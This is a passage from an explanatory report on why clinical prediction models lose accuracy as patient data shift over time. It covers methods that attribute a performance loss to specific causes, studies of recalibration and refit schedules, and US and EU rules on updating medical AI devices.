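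When no single event stands out, an analyst can divide the loss of performance into two parts. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 2% for patients under 65 and 10% for older patients, and both were correct in the training years. Since then, the share of older patients has grown from 30% to 50%, and their risk has risen to 16%. The table gives the Brier score (lower is better).

| Data | Share 65 or over | Score, under 65 | Score, 65 or over | Average score |
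|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old patients | 30% | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| Old patients, reweighted to the new ages | 50% | 0.020 | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| New patients | 50% | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.079 |

The middle row uses the importance weights described earlier. The rise from 0.041 to 0.055, 37% of the total, comes from the new age mix, because the middle row still uses the old risks. The remaining 63%, from 0.055 to 0.079, comes from the change in P(Y|X), because the age mix is the same in both rows.

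These percentages depend on the order of the steps. If the analyst changes the older patients' risk first and the age mix second, the conditional shift accounts for only 38%. The extra errors among older patients raise the overall error more when there are more older patients. Both orders are valid, but they assign this joint effect to different shifts.

The percentages also don't show how much the hospital would gain by updating the model. A model that correctly predicted 16% for the older patients would still have an average score of 0.077, so an update could undo only about 0.002 of the total rise of 0.038. The rest of the rise is due to more patients now having outcomes that are hard to predict.

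Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address the choice of order with a method called DISDE. They compare the old and new risks on a shared population that contains mostly the kinds of patients common to both periods. Each kind of patient gets a weight proportional to

P_old(x) × P_new(x) / (P_old(x) + P_new(x))

In the example, 39% of the shared population is 65 or over, and the conditional shift accounts for about half of the rise. When there are many features, the weights come from a domain classifier.

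DISDE divides the rest of the loss into two parts. One comes from familiar kinds of patients whose outcomes are hard to predict and who have become more common. Reweighting the old data may help with this part. The other comes from patients who were rare or absent in the training data, so the hospital needs to collect records of such patients. If the conditional part is large, the hospital may need new outcomes or new features. DISDE's published tests used employment data and satellite images, so they don't show how useful it is for hospitals.

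### Attribution methods on clinical data

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) split the loss further in *Why did the Model Fail?*, for example into the parts due to changes in age and to changes in vital signs for a given age. They apply the changes in every possible order and average how much each one adds to the loss. This average is called the Shapley value. In the example above, this method would also assign about half of the rise to each part.

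Researchers trained a model to predict death in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score rose by 0.037, and the method attributed 29.5% of this increase to age. Adding more older patients to the training data removed over a third of the performance loss and worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients.

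This test was partly artificial because the researchers created an age shift by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. It shows that the method can find a large change introduced deliberately, but provides less evidence that it can find real changes, which may be smaller and overlapping.

The method also requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Zhang and colleagues show that a change in the cause of a disease and a change in the disease's prevalence can produce the same loss, so the diagram determines which change the method attributes the loss to. For instance, on microscope slides from five hospitals, they attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in P(X). They assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at the slides. If they had assumed that the disease causes the image, they would have divided the loss between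 changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y) instead.

The method that Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) present in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* needs a less detailed diagram. They applied it to a readmission model at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who are poor or uninsured. The model's accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the loss came from covariate shift. A routine comparison of each feature's average would have helped little, because nearly every feature differed significantly between the two groups.

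The method singled out two diagnoses, a drug-induced or toxic condition and a mental or substance use disorder in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients had reported current or past substance use. But with 3,750 records from each group, the method could not establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. Their method, SHIFT, highlighted the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both the covariate shift and the conditional shift.

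The researchers suspected that the meaning of this feature had changed, and found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. A hospital could apply the same reasoning to changes over time. If one feature appears to explain both kinds of shift, staff should check how the software produces it before retraining the model.

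SHIFT uses part of the data to find a subgroup with a large drop in performance and the rest to test whether the drop is real. It defines subgroups only by patients' features, which avoids the main flaw in the insurance claims study's subgroup search. In a simulation in which the link between features and outcomes changed for a small group, SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of runs and MMD detected it in 6%. SHIFT missed it in the other 44% even with 8,000 records from each population.

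SHIFT has another weakness in small datasets. It lists a feature as a possible explanation unless a test rules it out, and a test with few records rules out very little. A long list of possible explanations may only mean that the hospital has too few outcomes.

For imaging models, the main changes to suspect are often in the scanner and in who labelled the scans. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans from four centres, labelled by seven people. Differences in labelling contributed most to the drop in performance when the labeller changed (7.4% on a measure of overlap), and differences in scanning contributed most when the centre changed (6.5%). Both figures varied between comparisons by more than their own size, so neither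 reliably predicts what a particular hospital would find.

All of these clinical tests compare hospitals, patient groups or labellers, not years. The calculations would be the same for two periods at one hospital, but finding the cause would probably be harder because changes over time overlap and outcomes arrive late.

Attribution methods also treat a sicker population and a faulty data feed alike if both produce the same recorded values. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that existing methods do not explicitly separate these causes. Logs of where each feature came from and how software transformed it can locate a fault, but they cannot measure its effect on the model. A hospital needs both the logs and an attribution method to establish that a particular fault harmed the model.

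### What hospitals do

ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reported a survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, 79% of those hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives a lower figure for the same year, 58.1%.

The lower figure probably counts only hospitals that monitored most or all of their models. The survey asked what proportion of its models each hospital had evaluated, and ASTP reports that fewer hospitals had evaluated most or all of them. Either way, a hospital that evaluated a model once after installing it could answer yes, so the figures don't show how many hospitals would notice a gradual decline.

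*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, repeats the 58.1% and adds that most of these hospitals had no continuous drift detection. The added claim is plausible, but its basis is unclear. As described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey's evaluation questions covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after introduction, but not drift detection in particular.

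Published research suggests that working monitoring systems are rare. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring but contained little evidence from routine care. One review covered 39 sources on monitoring, of which only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three of the 39 covered whether performance stayed equal between groups of patients, and only one of those described a system in clinical use. Some hospitals may monitor their models without publishing the results.

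El Arab and colleagues also found few agreed standards for which measures to track, how large a change should prompt action, or what that action should be. Responsibility is often unclear too, and an alarm is of little use if nobody has the job of finding its cause. Three quarters of the hospitals in the ASTP survey said more than one group was accountable for evaluating their AI, and an interview study describes a "responsibility vacuum" in monitoring.

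## Which repairs keep a model accurate?

Once a hospital knows why its model has become less accurate, it can choose a repair. The smallest repair changes one number in the model, and the largest replaces the whole model. Larger repairs can correct more kinds of error, but they require more data from recent patients with known outcomes and are more likely to fit chance patterns in that data.

### Recalibrate, refit or replace

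Logistic recalibration uses the same equation that measures calibration, but applies it to the predictions:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

An intercept update estimates only the intercept a and keeps the slope b at 1, so it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Estimating b as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. A refit keeps the model's features and re-estimates their weights. A new model can use different features, a different method or a different outcome.

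Suppose an old model gives each of 1,000 recent patients a predicted risk of either 5% or 40%. It predicts 120 cases in total, but only 90 occur.

| Old prediction | Patients | Had the outcome | After an intercept update | After updating intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 3.4% | 5% |
| 40% | 200 | 50 (25%) | 31.2% | 25% |

The intercept update (a = −0.39) gets the total right, but it makes the low-risk predictions too low and leaves the high-risk ones too high. Updating both a and b (to −0.80 and 0.73) corrects both groups.

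Neither update changes the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the 200 high-risk patients consist of 100 with heart failure, whose risk is still 40%, and 100 others, whose risk has dropped to 10%. Recalibration would assign all 200 a risk of 25%. A refit could separate the two groups if heart failure is one of the model's features.

The three repairs also need different amounts of data. The 1,000 patients are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.18 either way. With only 100 patients, nine of whom had the outcome, the margin would be about 0.56, so the true slope could easily be 1 when the estimate is 0.73. An intercept update would also be imprecise, because the correct factor for the odds could be half or double the estimate. A refit with 50 features would have to estimate 51 numbers from the same few cases. According to *Open questions and research gaps for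 monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, retraining on recent patients can overfit and may do no better than recalibration.

### Which repair suits which shift

| What changed | Smallest repair that can work | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients, and the model is right for each kind | None | Possibly a lower AUROC |
| Only the prevalence, or everyone's odds by the same factor | Intercept update | Nothing |
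| Features became less informative | Intercept and slope | Weaker ranking |
| Some features' effects on risk | Refit | Errors until enough outcomes arrive |
| The name, code or unit of a field | Mapping old and new fields to one concept | Detail lost in the mapping |
| A factor the model lacks, such as vaccination | New model with that feature | Errors until enough outcomes arrive |

If only the prevalence has changed and the hospital knows the new value, it can use prior correction to update the intercept without any individual outcomes. In the third row, a refit would be more precise than recalibration, because recalibration shrinks the effect of every feature even if only one laboratory test has become noisier and should count for less.

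A hospital should repair a faulty data feed before it refits a model. A model refitted while the heart rate field is empty will not use heart rate, even after someone restores the field. None of the repairs in the table is enough when doctors act on the model's warnings, because the recorded outcomes then reflect treatment as well as the patients' risk.

### Ten schedules at a children's hospital

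The most detailed evidence on how often to refit comes from Perth Children's Hospital. Williams and colleagues used 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024, 20.2% of which ended in admission. Their model combined several methods and used triage data and nurses' notes. They used the first year for initial training, then went through the next five in chronological order, always testing the model on visits later than those it had been trained on.

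| Refitted | AUROC | Average daily bed error | Median daily bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Every two weeks | 0.843 | 2.61 | 2.17 |
| Every month | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Every year | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 | 2.82 |
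| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

Monthly refitting was not significantly worse than weekly refitting and needed a quarter of the computing. The unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds a day, when the hospital was admitting about 38 children a day. With weekly refitting, the AUROC fell only to 0.838, and the error dropped to 1.78 beds a day.

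However, longer intervals between refits did not always increase the error. Refitting every six months gave a smaller average error than refitting every three, and refitting every two years was slightly better than refitting every year. At the adult and children's department elsewhere in Perth, refitting every six months also did no worse than refitting every three.

A few very bad weeks partly explain this. They raised the three-month schedule's average, but its median stayed below the six-month schedule's. One poorly fitted model could have caused those weeks, because it would have stayed in use until the next refit.

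The timing of each refit probably matters too. The data changed sharply in January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. After that, a domain classifier could tell new visits from those of 2018–2019 with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. If the schedules ran from July 2019, the two-year refits fell in July 2021, six months before the change, and in July 2023. The only three-year refit fell in July 2022, when half a year of the new data was available. That would explain how the three-year schedule matched the weekly schedule's overall AUROC despite having a large bed error. Williams and colleagues suggest refitting whenever the bed error crosses a set limit, which would time refits to changes in the data.

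The study compared complete refits only with leaving the model unchanged, so it does not show that refitting was necessary. The unchanged model predicted too few admissions. Updating its intercept would have corrected the total, which the bed error depends on, but could not have recovered the 0.04 of AUROC that weekly refitting preserved in 2024.

The paper describes its bed errors as an average of each day's absolute error. But even a perfectly calibrated model with the weekly model's Brier score of 0.113 would miss by about 3.7 beds on an average day, just by chance. The researchers therefore probably averaged the errors over each week first, so that a surplus on Monday could offset a shortfall on Tuesday. A bed manager should expect larger errors on single days.

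Frequent refitting was also easy at this hospital because staff know within hours whether a child has been admitted, and one refit took about five minutes on four powerful graphics processors. A model that predicts death within a year could not be refitted on last week's patients, because no one would yet know which of them would survive the year.

### Keeping the old model as well

Refitting a model on recent patients discards what it had learned from earlier ones. In *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested a way to retain that earlier learning while updating the model. They used the records of 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center to predict acute kidney injury in hospital. They trained a gradient boosting model on data from 2010 and 2011, then refitted it separately for each year from 2012 to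 2017.

The gain in AUROC from refitting grew roughly linearly over the six years but never exceeded 0.051. The study probably overstates this gain, because it tested each refitted model on other patients from the same year, whereas a hospital can only refit on past years. It also measured performance by AUROC, which does not measure calibration, although the incidence of kidney injury had fallen from 16.9% to 12.8% and such a change mainly affects calibration.

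Their own method has three steps:

1. Continue training the old model on the new year's patients.
2. Fit a second model to the new year's patients alone.
3. Use logistic regression to combine the two models' predictions, with weights that depend on how well each predicts the new outcomes.

The combination ranked patients better than the refitted model in every comparison. This is especially plausible for severe kidney injury, which affected fewer than 250 patients in any year, too few to train a model with thousands of features. Older records also helped in the smaller COVID-19 dataset, which had few recent patients.

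### Training for robustness in advance

Other methods are meant to prepare a model for shifts that have not happened yet. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested several of these methods on intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, in four periods between 2008 and 2019. The neural networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

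When ordinary networks trained on data from 2008–2010 were tested on later periods, their AUROC fell most for sepsis, by up to 0.090. Among 100 new patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, this drop meant missing roughly one more case than doctors would have expected from the original test.

The robust methods were of two kinds. Domain generalisation trains a model to find patterns that hold in every training period, or gives extra weight to the period with the worst predictions. Domain adaptation also uses data from patients in the new period, without their outcomes, and trains the network to represent old and new patients in similar ways. The researchers used between 100 and 1,500 of these new patients for adaptation.

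Neither family of methods did better overall than ordinary training on the same years, 2008–2016. A few models were slightly better and others slightly worse. When the researchers tuned the methods, the part meant to add robustness usually hardly affected training at the best settings, and stronger settings didn't help.

Newer data made more difference than the robust methods. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 raised the AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049 compared with training on 2008–2010 alone. Training on 2017–2019 itself added up to another 0.071. The robust methods had only three earlier periods from which to learn what stays constant. Methods that make old and new patients look alike to the network also cannot detect that the same findings now carry a different risk.

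### Foundation models over time

A foundation model for health records is first trained on many patients' records, without labels for the outcome it will later be used to predict. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained such models on Stanford's records to predict which codes a patient would receive on the next day of care. They then froze each model and fitted a logistic regression to its summary of each patient. For comparison, they fitted another logistic regression to simple indicators of which codes and abnormal results each patient had.

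Both versions were trained on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested on admissions up to 2021. On the two outcomes for which the simple version lost accuracy, the foundation model lost about 3% of its AUROC after five to nine years, compared with 7% for the simple version. For transfer to intensive care, the foundation model had lost 3.3% by 2017–2021 and the simple version 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however, the foundation model lost more (7.3%) than the simple version (4.4%).

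Calibration results were mixed, and sometimes worse with the foundation model. A hospital might therefore get a more durable ranking of patients but still have to recalibrate the predicted risks. Pretraining on more patients, up to 1.8 million, improved the larger type of network, but the bigger datasets also included later years, so more recent data may explain part of the gain. The model received both each code and its broader category, which may have helped it handle changes in coding.

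Language models can learn from clinical notes in the same way. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Lang1, a family of models, at NYU Langone Health in New York on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of patient records, mixed with web text. They then fine-tuned the models on notes with known outcomes, mostly from 2013 to May 2021, and tested them on notes from 2024.

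The billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.77 for readmission and 0.96 for death in hospital in 2024. Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger models with more clinical pretraining stay more accurate over time. But the unlabelled notes ran to 2023, so the model had already learned how doctors wrote in the intervening years, and only the outcome labels were three years old. This supports a cheaper update, in which a hospital adds recent notes without waiting for their outcomes. Still, a single pretraining run for this model took about 30 days on 64 processors and would cost around $180,000.

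General language models without fine-tuning did far worse on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.72. Those models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now well behind the best available, so the gap may have narrowed. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test of how well such models perform as practice changes, using 250 admissions from each of the four periods in MIMIC-IV.

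### ADAPT and its decay curves

In January 2026, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, presented a method called ADAPT that uses a model's past changes as a guide to its future ones:

1. Fit a separate regression model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Mix the coefficients of these models in different proportions, and keep the mixtures that still predict well for current patients held out from training. These represent plausible futures.
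3. Choose the coefficients that perform best in the worst of these futures.

The hospital needs only the old models' coefficients, not the old patients' records. The researchers used ADAPT to predict suicide attempts within a year among patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They measured ageing as the share of a new model's advantage over chance that an older model has lost:

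ageing = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

The comparison included two existing methods, TransGLM and Maximin, and a model trained on pooled data from all years. TransGLM pulls the current year's model towards similar models from past years. Maximin optimises for the mixture of all past years on which the model would perform worst, even if that mixture is a poor match for current patients.

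| Method | AUROC in its own year | Ageing after 2 years | Ageing after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Over eight years, AUROC fell by roughly 0.024 for ADAPT and 0.036 for the pooled model. A model trained only on the current year started at 0.763 and lost more than 17% of its advantage over the same period. Maximin declined least over the longest gap, but it started out so inaccurate that an eight-year-old ADAPT model would still have been better. This fits the 2022 intensive care results, in which guarding against the worst past period brought no benefit. ADAPT differs mainly in that it rules out possible futures that contradict the current data.

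The researchers also applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. ADAPT again had the highest AUROC and lost 2.6% of its advantage in two years.

These curves don't measure calibration. The researchers included every suicide attempt but only 20 other patients for each one, so the raw predicted risks would be far too high for use in a clinic. They also grouped related diagnosis codes before training, which reduced the effect of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on every method. ADAPT relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past and present, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event would require other measures.

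### The case against frequent updates

An update can look like an improvement by chance. Suppose developers try ten candidate models, none of which is better than the current one, and the measured difference in AUROC has a random error of about 0.01. The best of the ten will appear about 0.015 better. If the developers install it, they gain nothing, and if they repeat this often enough, the model may slowly get worse.

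*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often accepted updates fail to improve a model, using five collections of datasets. Under a rule that accepted any update with a higher validation score, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on held-out data. Most of these had shown only a small gain in validation. Of the updates that raised the validation score by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were no real improvement, compared with at most 4% of those that raised it by more than two points.

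The proposed remedy, BRIDGE, selects an update using two thirds of the labelled data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating so that each third is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. In the 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero. However, these tasks came from six sources, and the reduction is not statistically clear when each source is counted once.

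A test this strict will also reject some small but real improvements. That does little harm if the current model is stable, but if the model is deteriorating, as in Perth after January 2022, every rejected update leaves it in use. The test also needed up to 2,430 labelled patients per task in these experiments, and a small hospital might take years to collect that many recent ones.

Refitting a model more often also gives it more chances to learn from patients who were saved because of its warnings, and so to stop warning about similar patients.

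Updates can also change how many alerts staff receive. With an alert threshold of 30%, the intercept update in the first example would keep all 200 alerts, while updating the slope as well would remove all of them, even though both versions rank the patients identically. A hospital therefore has to review its threshold with each update, and frequent updates could change the number of alerts from month to month.

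An updated model may flag different patients even if the number of alerts stays the same. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, cite earlier work showing that retraining a model on the same data changed individual patients' predictions but not the AUROC. Their own study examined the larger change of adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission from the emergency department. Some patients still have no results three hours after arrival.

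The researchers compared this update with an ordinary refit on 78,475 visits to one US hospital. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The version with laboratory results caught more admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it caught 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary refit. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

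Patients with worrying results had moved up the list and displaced those who had not been tested. A seriously ill patient could therefore lose an alert although nothing about that patient had changed. A separate threshold for patients without results restored most or all of the lost alerts with almost no drawback, whereas better calibration did not prevent the losses. A hospital that adds a feature to repair a model should check how the model then performs for patients who lack that feature.

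There is little evidence from daily clinical use on how often to update a model. El Arab and colleagues describe a review in which support for automated retraining came largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data. The Perth update schedules were also tested by replaying old records.

### What the rules allow

In the United States, a company must submit a cleared medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Refitting a model can easily count as such a change. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the company use a predetermined change control plan instead. The plan describes which changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make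 those changes without a new submission.

Such a plan could cover a monthly refit with a fixed acceptance test. A plan for an unexpected shift would be harder to write. After launch, companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of calibration.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires more active monitoring. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also submit substantial changes to their notified body, the independent organisation that certifies all but the lowest-risk devices. A hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid certification if it meets certain conditions, including reviewing experience from clinical use and correcting any problems.

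The EU's AI Act contains a provision similar to the American plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, changes that its developer specified in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification and do not need a new assessment. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. These duties do not apply yet.

Contracts can restrict a hospital more than the law does. *Open questions and research gaps* notes that hospitals have full control over models they develop themselves, but licences for commercial models may forbid even local recalibration. Some owners update their models regularly, such as the American College of Surgeons, which revises its surgical risk models twice a year and announces recent changes in a banner on its risk calculator. If the owner does not, a hospital that finds a licensed model miscalibrated may have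 to wait for the next release or switch the model off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alert.
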